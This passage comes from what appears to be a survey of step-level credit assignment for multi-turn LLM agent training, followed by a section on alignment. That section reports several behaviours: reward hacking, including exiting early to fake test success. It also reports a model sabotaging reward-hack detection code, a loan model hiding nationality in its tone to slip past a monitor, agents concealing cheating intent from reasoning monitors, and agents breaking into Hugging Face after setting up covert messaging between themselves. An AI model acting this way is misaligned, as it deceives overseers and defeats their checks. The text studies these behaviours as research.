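For the ten-token response, suppose both outputs are exact and α = 1. When the model takes the key, the tokens up to and including "take" have an average token advantage of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and the later ones have 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. Subtracting the mean leaves +0.2 and −0.2. Adding the turn's advantage gives +0.6 for the first five tokens and +0.2 for the last five. When the model writes "leave", the signs are reversed, so the credit for the tokens before the choice averages out to zero over many episodes. The tokens after the choice still get some credit although they make no difference.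 That credit is the same whichever tokens the model chooses there, so it adds noise but doesn't favour any token.

Chen and colleagues compared VETTA with critics that work at only one level and with methods without a critic. The table shows success rates in per cent. The models had 7 billion parameters, except in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle that a 3-billion-parameter model played from images. ScienceWorld is a set of text-based science tasks.

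| Task | GiGPO | Best single-level critic | VETTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 90.2 | 94.3 | 95.5 |
| WebShop | 75.2 | 74.8 | 76.0 |
| ScienceWorld | 40.2 | 50.7 | 52.2 |
| Sokoban, final reward only | 63.8 | 78.1 | 84.9 |
| Sokoban, frequent rewards | 47.7 | 78.7 | 80.7 |

Most of these leads are small. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, VETTA reached 91.9% on ALFWorld and 73.8% on WebShop, about 6 points ahead of the best alternative on each. The paper doesn't compare VETTA with HGPO, whose published figure for the same model on ALFWorld is 92.8%. The reported error margins come from testing the same trained model several times, so they don't measure how much results would vary if training were repeated.

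The critic needs little compute because it keeps only the first 2 of the language model's 28 layers. This cut its median time per training step from 152 seconds to 20 on ALFWorld, and from 92 to 8 on WebShop, or about 4% of the total. Success rates were also higher than with all 28 layers.

Further tests on WebShop, with the smaller model, varied the credit given to the agent and the values that the critic learned.

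| Credit given to the agent | Critic learns both values | Critic learns only that value |
|---|---|---|
| Turns only | 59.8% | 68.0% |
| Tokens only | 67.4% | 44.8% |
| Turns plus tokens, mean not subtracted | 55.0% | n/a |
| VETTA | 72.8% | n/a |

Simply adding the two kinds of credit did worse than using either alone. Learning both values improved the token credit but made the turn credit less useful, and the paper doesn't explain why. The combination rule matters, but these figures don't show whether VETTA credited any particular turn or token correctly.

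### TRACE: measuring how likely the right answer has become

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, train agents that search for the answer to a question, which the training program already knows. After each search or opened page, a frozen copy of the original model calculates how likely it would be to write the correct answer next. Let *ℓₖ* be the average log-probability of the answer's tokens after *k* tool calls. The remaining gap and the credit for the next call are

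$$d_k = -\ell_k + 0.1, \qquad \delta_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

A search that halves the gap earns a credit of log 2, about 0.69, whether the gap falls from 4 to 2 or from 0.2 to 0.1. A search that adds nothing earns 0. The sum of these credits depends only on the first and last gaps, so an agent can't raise it by adding pointless searches.

A search may only list links, and the useful evidence appears when the agent opens one. Each turn's credit is therefore an average over that turn and the next two, weighted 1 : 0.8 : 0.64. If opening a page earns 1 and the turns around it earn nothing, the search just before it receives 0.8/2.44 = 0.33. With this averaging, the total no longer depends only on the first and last gaps. One unit of progress adds 0.41 to the total if it occurs in the first turn and 1.71 if it occurs in the last, because the averages near the end cover fewer turns. The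 last turns also receive part of the credit for the final result. The program multiplies the turn credit by 0.2 and adds it to GRPO's advantage.

In the key-and-door game, the chance of winning takes the place of the probability of the right answer. Taking the key raises this chance from 0.5 to 0.9 and earns +1.35, while leaving the key lowers it to 0.1 and earns −1.11. The signs are right, but the sizes no longer match the change in the chance of winning. A turn equally likely to lead to either outcome would earn +0.12 on average, even though the average chance of winning would still be 0.5.

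Tao and colleagues trained agents on invented questions that took several documents to answer, and allowed up to 60 tool calls. They compared TRACE with GRPO, GiGPO and GSPO. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that limits updates per sequence instead of per token. BrowseComp-Plus measures search within a fixed collection of documents, and the average also includes three tests that use the open web.

| Model and test | Untrained | GRPO | GSPO | GiGPO | TRACE |
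|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, BrowseComp-Plus | 7.2 | 30.0 | 29.7 | 27.7 | 35.6 |
| 4B, average of four tests | 13.4 | 29.5 | 28.2 | 26.5 | 34.0 |
| 30B, BrowseComp-Plus | 8.4 | 36.4 | 39.7 | 33.0 | 42.6 |
| 30B, average of four tests | 16.7 | 32.5 | 33.3 | 29.7 | 38.1 |

GiGPO did worse than GRPO in every row, unlike on ALFWorld and WebShop. This may be because search agents rarely see exactly the same state twice, which leaves GiGPO with few steps to compare. TRACE avoids the problem by scoring each attempt separately.

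The method adds one pass of the frozen model over all the intermediate points and needs no additional continuations. But it requires a known and fairly short answer, which many agent tasks don't have. It is also sensitive to its settings: with the smaller model on BrowseComp-Plus, averaging over too many turns reduced the score to 28.9, below GRPO's 30.0, and giving the turn credit too much weight reduced it to 31.1. Tao and colleagues ran each of these tests only once and advise readers to treat small differences as indications of direction.

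### Decision models: asking whether a step made progress

Fan and colleagues obtain step scores by asking a separate model. A *decision model* answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. They used Jev 1.13, a commercial model that they neither trained nor adapted. It reads the log of an episode and gives each step a probability, *p*, that the step made progress. The program compares this with the scores of all the steps in the attempts at the same task, which have mean μ and standard deviation σ:

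$$c_t = \frac{p_t - \mu}{\max(\sigma,\, 0.1)}, \qquad A_t = A^{\text{RL}}_t + w\,c_t$$

Here *A*^RL is the advantage from an existing method, such as GRPO, and *w* is a weight. The credit exists even if every attempt fails. In the nine failed groups at the start of training on ALFWorld, steps that went somewhere new or handled an object made up 21% of all steps, but 93% of the 10% of steps with the highest credit.

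Comparing a step with other steps can also train the agent to behave wrongly. On WebShop, an untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so its purchases scored 0.08 on average and its searches 0.46. In a trial run, purchases fell from 39 to 23 per 128 episodes within three rounds of training. Fan and colleagues therefore compared each WebShop step only with others of the same kind, such as one purchase with another, so the credits for each kind sum to zero in every group. In the key-and-door game, a program that treated taking and leaving the key as different kinds of action would give each an average credit of zero, and the agent would have to learn the choice from the final result.

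The table shows success rates in per cent before and after adding the decision model's credit. GraphGPO credits steps by how close they are to success in a graph of the states the attempts visited.

| Method it was added to | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3 → 90.0 | 63.7 → 92.9 | 59.1 → 72.2 |
| GiGPO | 86.3 → 91.3 | 86.6 → 93.5 | 66.1 → 69.6 |
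| GraphGPO | 88.6 → 94.0 | 88.3 → 93.6 | 73.8 → 75.9 |

Scoring took less than 2% of the training time and cost under $20 per ALFWorld run. Training took less time than with GRPO alone because episodes became shorter.

### Whether decision models have solved credit assignment

Fan and colleagues write that "the last mile of agentic RL is now closed by decision models". By "the last mile", they mean turning an episode's result into credit for its individual steps. Their evidence comes from one 1.5-billion-parameter policy model on ALFWorld and WebShop. They ran the comparisons in the table themselves, but copied the figures for PPO and HGPO from other papers, which tested on different episodes.

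The gain over GRPO on ALFWorld is large and well supported. It appeared in all three training runs, and the 95% interval in familiar rooms was 17 to 30 points. The lead over GiGPO is less certain. GRPO with the decision model's credit added was clearly ahead of GiGPO in new rooms but not in familiar ones. On two-object tasks in familiar rooms, it succeeded 66.7% of the time, compared with 81.1% for GiGPO.

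The comparison with critics is weaker than it looks because the copied PPO result for ALFWorld, 54.4%, comes from a version of PPO that doesn't pass credit between turns. According to Chen and colleagues, it calculates advantages separately within each response. VETTA's critic does pass credit between turns, and VETTA scores 91.9% on ALFWorld and 73.8% on WebShop, close to the decision model's 90.0% and 72.2% with GRPO.

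On WebShop, 91% of the test goals also occurred in training. Fan and colleagues repeated the comparison with GRPO on goals that the agent hadn't trained on, and found an improvement from 69.2% to 77.0%. The benefit therefore doesn't depend on repeated goals, but its size is uncertain because they ran each method only once.

Fan and colleagues contrast their method with hand-written rules, but their questions also contain advice about the task. For ALFWorld, they tell the decision model to approve of going to unsearched places that could hold a needed object, and to disapprove of returning to searched places without a reason. The agents trained with this model behaved accordingly, with new places accounting for 38% of their steps, compared with 24% for GiGPO's agents. This made them more thorough but not faster. In familiar rooms, they solved 53% of tasks within ten steps, compared with 63%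 for GiGPO's agents, although they had solved more by the fifty-step limit.

The decision model also sees whether the episode succeeded before it scores the steps. Its scores don't just repeat the outcome, which explained only 7% of their variation in one ALFWorld run, while the kind of step explained 39%. Other researchers can query the model but can't inspect it or its training data. According to the paper, the added credit isn't potential-based shaping and can change the policy that training converges to. The scores were a useful training signal on two tasks and took few resources to produce, but the results don't show that decision models solve credit assignment in general.

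### When denser credit doesn't help

The quality of the judge can determine whether step scores help at all. *TRIAGE* (2026) uses a language model to label each step as decisive progress (1), useful exploration (0.5), no progress (−0.1) or regression (−0.5), then adds a fraction of that score to GRPO's advantage. The judge's input includes up to five steps before and after the one it labels, but not the final result. The table gives success rates for a 7-billion-parameter agent, averaged over ten training runs.

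| Training signal | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 79.6% | 70.1% |
| With labels from a judge that doesn't reason first | 76.8% | 65.4% |
| With labels from the same judge, reasoning first | 83.1% | 73.5% |
| Reasoning first and citing evidence for each label | 87.5% | 77.2% |

Both kinds of judge scored every step, so they gave the same amount of feedback. Training with the less careful judge still produced a worse agent than training on the final result alone. With ten runs for each method, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

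Another risk is putting too much of the credit on a few steps. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) compared uniform credit with concentrating a fixed total on particular turns. In its tasks, success depended on five to eight turns, so a single large credit could reach only about one of them. For example, if six turns all have to be right and the total credit is 6, uniform credit gives each turn 1, while giving all 6 to one turn leaves the other five without any signal from that episode.

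Concentrated credit did worse than uniform credit, and moving the concentrated credit to random turns did not lower performance further. Further tests with an 8-billion-parameter model and four random seeds gave credit only to document reads known to be relevant, to the same number of random reads, or to steps that wrote something. With equal numbers of credited turns, none of these choices had a reliable advantage. The paper describes this as a failure to find a benefit from targeting, not proof that targeting makes no difference. The result also applies to a fixed total of credit, whereas TRACE and the decision-model method keep GRPO's credit for every turn and add to it, so they don't leave any turns out.

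### What multi-turn training improves

An agent can succeed more often without making better individual decisions. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, compared a model before and after GRPO training. They placed both versions in the same states, sampled 16 actions from each and scored them. In FrozenLake, a grid game where the player must avoid holes in the ice, they scored each action by its exact value, assuming the best possible play afterwards. In a programming task, they used the share of tests the code passed at each step.

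| | FrozenLake | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| States where the trained model chose better actions | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| The same, just after an inserted error | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Success from states after an error, before training | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Success from states after an error, after training | 51.3% | 38.5% |

Training mainly improved the model's ability to recover from mistakes, so its advantage depended on having enough turns. When Zhu and colleagues reduced the number of turns allowed, the trained model's lead shrank, and on some tasks it disappeared or reversed. During training on the programming task, the reward for whole episodes rose by 0.33 while the average score per step fell by 0.10.

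These step scores differ slightly from advantages. The FrozenLake values assume perfect play afterwards, whereas an advantage assumes the agent keeps its present policy. Suppose a player who leaves the key can pick up a coin worth 0.5 instead. With perfect play afterwards, taking the key is worth 0.9 and leaving it 0.6. A player who fails to use the key half the time gets only 0.5 from taking it, so leaving it is the better choice for that player. Under a score that assumes perfect play, leaving the key would be a mistake. In the programming task, a step that prints a value to find a bug might also score poorly, even if it leads to the solution.

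Zhu and colleagues also tested whether denser credit improves performance with few turns. In FrozenLake, a small game with known action-values, both GiGPO and rewards equal to those exact values helped considerably. On BFCL, a more realistic test of using software tools, no exact values were available, and GiGPO and PPO performed about the same as GRPO. Zhu and colleagues suggest varying the turn limit during training instead, which improved results across different limits without requiring step scores.

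### Whether success rates show that the credit was accurate

Very different credits can produce the same success rate. The table applies several rules to the key-and-door game. For the decision model, it uses assumed scores of 0.9 for taking the key, 0.1 for leaving it, and 0.8 each for walking down the corridor and opening the door.

| Rule | Taking the key | Leaving the key | Walking down the corridor with the key |
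|---|---|---|---|
| True advantage | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| GRPO, without dividing by the standard deviation | +0.4 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Change in answer likelihood, one step | +1.35 | −1.11 | 0 |
| Decision model, compared with all steps | +0.74 | −2.22 | +0.37 |

Every rule gives taking the key more credit than leaving it, so an agent trained with any of them learns to take it and wins 90% of the time. The success rate is the same even though two of the rules also credit the corridor, and the likelihood and decision-model rules give credits of the wrong size. Accurate credit can also fail to raise the success rate, for example if the agent never finds the key.

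In real tasks, a higher success rate shows that the whole training recipe worked better, but not that each step's score matched the step's effect on the chance of success. Step scores can also help by encouraging exploration, discouraging wasted actions or providing a signal when every attempt fails. For example, the decision model's agents searched more new places because the question favoured doing so. Their higher success rate supports using that question, but doesn't show that the individual scores were accurate.

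Fan and colleagues tested the scores themselves on recorded ALFWorld episodes that mixed expert and random actions. Picking up an object that the task named scored 0.92 on average, and picking up any other object scored 0.07. These averages show that the model recognizes relevant actions, but they don't show how much each action changed the chance of success, which also depends on what the agent does next.

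*From Reasoning to Agentic* therefore treats critics, judges and models that score steps as proxies until researchers have checked them against continuations or deliberate changes to an action. In ALFWorld, this check would compare the scores with replays from restored states. The replay audit described earlier suggests that 16 continuations per action could test the scores of the most decisive steps, but would not reliably test the other scores.

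## How dense rewards and long credit horizons affect alignment

Alignment research studies whether a trained system does what its designers intend. One argument in the field is that denser rewards make this less likely, based on three premises. First, rewards for intermediate steps are proxies, or stand-ins, for the real goal. Second, where the proxy and the goal differ, training leads the agent to earn high reward in ways nobody intended, which is called *reward hacking*. Third, the agent keeps the habits it learns this way. There is evidence for all three premises, but much of it also applies to sparse rewards.

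### Intermediate rewards as proxies

A designer who rewards an intermediate step assumes that the step helps achieve the goal. This assumption can be wrong, as it was for the bicycle agent that rode in circles. Rewarding the goal itself, such as winning a game of chess, doesn't require this assumption.

More rewards also leave more room for error. If each score can be off by up to 0.1, a single final score is off by at most 0.1, but the total of 50 step scores can be off by as much as 5. The errors may not cancel, because a judge that overrates one kind of step will overrate it every time.

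Most final rewards are proxies too. Chess is unusual because its result is exactly what the designer wants. A programming task usually rewards passing tests, which a program can do without solving the problem, and the agent that drove its boat in circles in a lagoon was exploiting the game's own score.

Even checking an answer against the correct one can go wrong. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on maths problems with rewards for both individual steps and verified answers. At step 361 of one run, the verifier began to accept long, highly repetitive responses as correct, and training collapsed four steps later. Giving these responses no reward didn't help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways that the repetition detector missed. The run also used step rewards at double strength, so it doesn't isolate the effect of outcome rewards,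 but Cheng and colleagues attribute the collapse to the responses that the verifier wrongly accepted.

Step rewards can also catch faults that a final reward misses. A reviewer who reads a program may notice that it contains a list of the expected answers, which a test of its output can't detect. Some dense rewards also don't change which policy is best. Under the shaping theorem, this is true even when the potential is badly wrong. The premise is therefore strongest for step scores that are added to the reward and never subtracted later.

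### Demski's argument that credit needs a model

If every method of assigning credit relies on some model of what causes reward, a designer can't avoid proxies by using only the final result. Demski (2019) argues for a similar claim in *The Credit Assignment Problem*, though he calls part of the essay conjectural.

Demski starts from a difference between learning to predict and learning to act. A program that predicts the weather can be corrected towards the weather that actually occurred, while a program that acts receives only the reward for what it did. In the key-and-door game, a player who leaves the key and wins receives a 1, which doesn't show which move earned it or whether taking the key would have done better. Demski calls this the "gradient gap", because the feedback doesn't indicate which way to change the policy.

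A model can link an action to a later reward. The critic in an actor-critic method is one example, since a rise in its prediction after an action suggests that the action was good. Demski also counts dividing experience into episodes, such as separate games, as a model, because doing so means assuming that no reward in one episode depends on an action in another, though an animal can't divide its life this way.

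The main objection is that the plain policy gradient needs no estimate of what other actions would have earned, yet its updates are still correct on average. Demski accepted this but replied that the method still depends on episodes. A reader then suggested crediting every earlier action with a weight that shrinks over time, much as an eligibility trace does, which requires no episodes. Demski first called this a fixed and rather bad model of which actions matter, but later withdrew that reply. He wrote that undeserved credit and blame should average out, and that the shrinking weight can represent how much the agent cares about distant rewards. He concluded that the method seemed to solve the problem, though it might still require an environment that keeps returning to similar situations.

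Other readers proposed Shapley values. Demski answered that computing them requires a model, because you have to know what would have happened without each part of the system. The counterfactual methods described earlier support his point, since they need replays or a simulator. He discusses evolution as a further counterexample, since it improves organisms without modelling anything. But evolution compares many genomes at once, whereas a single agent sees the result of only one action at a time.

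An agent can learn without a model of what causes reward, but the learning signal may be extremely noisy, which makes learning inefficient. This happened with the plain policy gradient in a long corridor of irrelevant choices. Developers therefore have good reason to use critics and judges, but the agent can then gain reward from their mistakes.

Demski gives an early example of that. In the classifier systems that John Holland began developing in the 1970s, simple rules competed to control behaviour, and a successful rule passed part of its reward back to the rules that had activated it. Some rules became parasites, collecting reward by activating useful rules without contributing anything. Demski infers that the part of a system that predicts needs protection from the part that acts, because the acting part could otherwise gain by corrupting the predictions.

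### How adding up step scores favours needless steps

A needless step in a reasoning model's answer can earn credit for being in the chain, as Holland's parasites did. Many developers score reasoning with a *process reward model*, a network trained to judge each step. The return is usually the sum of these scores, so if every acceptable step has a positive score, adding acceptable steps raises the total even when the answer doesn't need them.

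The key-and-door game shows how this happens. As in the earlier example, a judge scores taking the key at 0.9, leaving it at 0.1, and walking down the corridor and opening the door at 0.8 each. The player can now also stop to inspect the wall, which has no effect on the door but looks careful, so the judge gives it 0.8.

| What the player does | Steps | Sum of scores | Lowest score | Chance of winning |
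|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the key and goes straight to the door | 3 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 90% |
| Leaves the key and goes straight to the door | 3 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Leaves the key and inspects the wall twice | 5 | 3.3 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Takes the key and inspects the wall ten times | 13 | 10.5 | 0.8 | 90% |

Two inspections more than make up for leaving the key. Adding a reward of 1 for winning makes little difference. The direct route with the key then averages 3.4, while leaving the key and making three inspections averages 4.2.

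Inspecting a wall may well be sensible, so the judge made no gross mistake. The problem is adding up scores for how good each step looks. If each score measured the change in the chance of winning, inspections would score zero. TRACE's credits for searches have this property before it averages them over neighbouring turns.

Cheng and colleagues observed a slightly different hack. Their process reward model gave high scores to steps in which the language model planned its approach, and lower scores to many steps that did the calculation. They show a response that reached a wrong answer after three planning steps and six solution steps. In the table, a step's credit is the sum of the scores from that step onwards. The last column uses their alternative, which gives more weight to low scores.

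| Step | Score | Credit from adding scores | Credit from weighting low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, planning | 0.97 | +2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2, planning | 0.75 | +1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3, planning | 0.99 | +0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4, solution | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5, solution | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6, solution | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7, solution | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8, solution | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
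| 9, solution | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Adding the scores makes planning much more likely and solving less likely, even though the judge correctly gave the wrong steps negative scores. Models trained this way learned to plan without ever solving the problem.

### Scoring a solution by its weakest step

A chain of reasoning fails if one link fails, so Cheng and colleagues judge a solution by its lowest step score. If *w* is the worst of *n* steps and *rₜ* is the score of step *t*, the return from step *t* is

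$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

The steps before the worst one share the blame because they led to it, and the steps after it get nothing. With scores between −1 and 1, this return stays between −1 and 1 however long the answer is, whereas a sum over 50 steps can reach 50. In practice, the program multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results as usual:

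$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/\tau}}\, r_i$$

As the temperature τ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the worst step. The example in the table uses τ = 1, and the training runs used 0.1.

In the key-and-door table, this rule removes the reward for inspecting the wall and prevents other steps from making up for leaving the key. It doesn't discourage needless steps, since ten good-looking inspections still leave the lowest score at 0.8.

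With summed scores, training of the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math collapsed at training step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five sets of maths problems had fallen to about 30%, below the model's 39.5% before training. With the weakest-step rule, training was stable for more than 200 steps. The next table gives average accuracy in per cent. In the last column, the program scored steps on every problem but had the correct answer to only one problem in ten.

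| Model | Untrained | Step scores only | Verified answers only | Step scores and some answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |

Runs with step scores also needed about 30% as many training steps as runs with verified answers to reach the same accuracy on one of the problem sets. The combination's four-point lead on the 7-billion-parameter maths model is less reliable than it looks, because nearly all of it comes from one competition, AMC23, where the combination scored 82.5% and the other two methods each scored 60.0%. On the other four sets, the three methods average 45.4%, 45.3% and 46.0%.

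The weakest-step rule delayed hacking, but in every experiment that used step scores alone, the model eventually found another exploit, at training step 270 in the main run. It wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing instead of a solution. The process reward model scores each step without access to later ones, so it gave a harmless opening a high score even when no solution followed. Checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems reduced this kind of hacking. These results support combining the two kinds of reward, since checking the final answer can catch an empty solution and step scores speed up learning.

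The rule also has a drawback that the accuracy figures don't measure separately. If a model makes an error and then corrects it, the error still has the lowest score, and the correction gets no credit because it comes after the worst step. Zhu and colleagues found that multi-turn training improved agents mainly by teaching them to recover from errors, so this drawback may matter more for agents than for maths.

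### Whether learned hacks persist

The alignment argument depends on the claim that learning to exploit a reward changes how an agent behaves elsewhere, which is a more serious problem than padded answers. The main evidence is a November 2025 Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. The researchers gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real training tasks that were vulnerable to those cheats. One cheat made the program exit early with a code that the test system treated as success.

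At about the time the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that training had never rewarded. It reasoned about harmful goals and cooperated with fictional malicious users. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage that code 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training on conversations then made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved in agent tasks.

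This is good evidence that the effects of a hack can spread and outlast later training. It isn't evidence against dense rewards in particular, because the cheats exploited tests of the finished program. The researchers also told the model about the cheats, so the study doesn't show how often a model would find them on its own.

They also found that when they told the model in its training instructions that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it cheated as much as before but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. What a model learns from a hack therefore seems to depend on how it interprets the hack, as well as on the reward. Developers who can't remove every exploit may still be able to limit the damage this way.

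### Multi-step reward hacking

Long credit horizons raise a separate concern. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, distinguish two kinds of reward hacking. In *single-step* hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters a user who then rates the answer highly. In *multi-step* hacking, the agent follows an undesired strategy that earns a high return only through two or more steps combined.

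Suppose the player in the key-and-door game can jam a sensor at the start instead of taking the key. The sensor then records a win whatever happens at the door. Neither jamming the sensor nor walking up to the locked door earns anything by itself, but together they earn 1, while taking the key earns 0.9 on average. Any method that accurately passes the final reward back will credit the jamming, so better credit assignment makes this hack easier to learn.

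Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect such strategies to become harder to detect as agents improve. An early step can undermine the evaluation of a later one, and a long plan may lead into situations that no human evaluator understands. They compare this with move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. The reward in Go was certain to be right, but when a reward may be wrong, an evaluator can't tell whether a baffling move is brilliant or exploits a flaw in the reward.

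### How MONA cuts credit short

Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA, stops later rewards from reinforcing earlier actions. Ordinary training chooses actions for the sum of present and future rewards. MONA trains the agent to choose

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \big[\, r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \,\big]$$

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. This is the same as setting the discount factor to zero and adding approval to each reward. The agent can still do things that pay off in the long run, but only if the overseer could see in advance why they would.

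Suppose the overseer in the sensor game doesn't understand what the sensor does. It slightly prefers taking the key.

| First action | Approval | Later reward, on average | Total under ordinary training | Total under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the key | 0.50 | 0.9 | 1.40 | 0.50 |
| Jam the sensor | 0.45 | 1.0 | 1.45 | 0.45 |

With the same approval scores, the agent learns to jam the sensor under ordinary training but to take the key under MONA, even though the overseer never detected the hack. On the podcast AXRP (2025), MONA co-author David Lindner explained that under MONA, the later reward gives the agent no incentive to take the earlier action. An overseer that doesn't understand how the hack works has no reason to approve of the step that prepares for it.

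Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this. When a MONA agent chooses an action, it has an incentive to influence the present state, reward and approval, but not later states or rewards, which an ordinary agent also has an incentive to influence. The MONA agent can still have an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present action. If jamming the sensor looked like useful maintenance and scored 0.55, MONA would teach the agent to jam it.

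MONA has the same weakness as an agent that counts only immediate shaping rewards, because later rewards can't correct a misleading score. This is deliberate, since the later rewards may be the ones that are wrong. MONA rewards every step, so it also shows that dense rewards are a separate matter from multi-step hacking, which comes from the length of the credit horizon.

### MONA's three tests

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three artificial tasks, using identical rewards for both.

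In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program, and earned reward if the program passed those tests. Its instructions told it to act as a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve. Another model checked that the tests were valid and correct, but not that they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, followed by poor programs that passed them. With MONA, it earned less reward but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. This held across ten training runs of each kind.

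In the second, the same model reviewed invented loan applications. It rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewrite. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. By design, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality, yet it almost never triggered the monitor, because it had learned to hide the information in the tone of its rewrites. For example, it wrote that a Welsh teacher's income and expenses gave her a very low debt-to-income ratio, but that the same figures left an otherwise identical English teacher with very little disposable income. With MONA, the model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and swapping the nationality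 did not change its decisions.

In the third task, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid earns 1 for each of two boxes it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the designers expect one box per episode. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push both into the hole. Episodes last at most 50 steps, so the extra steps lose at most 0.5, and an agent that plans far enough ahead always gains from the hack. Agents with long horizons learned it and fully myopic ones didn't. When the researchers started MONA training from a policy that already blocked the camera, the agent unlearned the hack, so this kind of behavior can fade once training no longer reinforces it.

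The horizon can also be set between the two extremes. In Camera Dropbox, noisy approval made the myopic agent less reliable, and a somewhat longer horizon restored good performance without reward hacking. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon achieved both. In a real task, though, nobody would know in advance how long a horizon is safe.

### What MONA costs and where it fails

The approval must not depend on what the action led to. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried having a frozen copy of a model finish the episode in simulation, and used the resulting reward as approval in place of the overseer's judgement. The agent soon learned again to encode nationality in the tone of its rewrites, because the frozen model responded to it. Several popular methods for scoring steps, including the repeated continuations in VinePPO, use outcomes in this way. They measure a step's effect on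 the reward more accurately than an overseer can, so they would also credit the first step of a hack.

An agent trained with MONA also misses good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. It would probably never have learned AlphaGo's move 37, for example. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think developers can still find and fix most hacks. They intend it for much more capable systems, or for cases where even a few disguised failures would be unacceptable.

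MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, a model could write code in one turn that recognizes each test input and returns the expected output, so each step must be small enough for the overseer to judge. Removing the incentive for multi-step hacks also doesn't guarantee that a model won't attempt them. Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that short-sighted training may still produce a system that plans ahead internally, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pursue hacks that its training doesn't encourage.

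There is little independent evidence. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the data the original researchers released for a neural-network version of the grid task. After ordinary training, the agent hacked 91.5% of the time. After MONA training, it hacked 0.0% of the time and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. The check confirms the reported contrast but did not involve rerunning the experiments.

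Heath's own experiments replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely an action was to belong to intended behaviour or to a hack, and the difference between the two estimates served as the approval. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The result could mean that learned approval is safe but trains the agent slowly, or only that the agent had learned very little. Heath ran most configurations only once.

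### Why some developers keep reasoning text out of the reward

In the loan task, the monitor penalized mentions of nationality, and the model used nationality without mentioning it. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers check that text for signs of cheating. Rewarding the text for how it looks encourages the model to write reasoning that looks good, which may differ from the reasoning that leads to its action.

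In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI had a second model read a coding agent's reasoning, and it often caught the agent planning to cheat. When they added a penalty for such plans to the reward, the agent often kept cheating but stopped writing down its intention. They recommended that developers avoid strong training pressure on reasoning text, even if this leaves some bad behaviour uncorrected, because the text is more useful as evidence than as a training target.

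Keeping the text out of the reward removes only one cause of misleading reasoning. In one loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so the model earned more for mentioning nationality. It still hid the information in its tone. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training, which made a hidden code easier to learn than mentioning it openly. The final reward also shapes the reasoning, since GRPO gives every token of a successful attempt the same credit.

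This policy conflicts with some methods for denser credit. A process reward model that scores each reasoning step by how it reads applies the pressure the OpenAI researchers warn about. RREDCoT and VinePPO instead score a piece of reasoning by its effect on the answer, so they don't reward it for looking innocent. They could still reinforce reasoning that leads to a rewarded hack.

### The scorer in the Hugging Face incident

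In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The most detailed independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

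The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that required them to use a specified software weakness to retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proved they had got in. A mistake had made some of the tasks impossible. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages.

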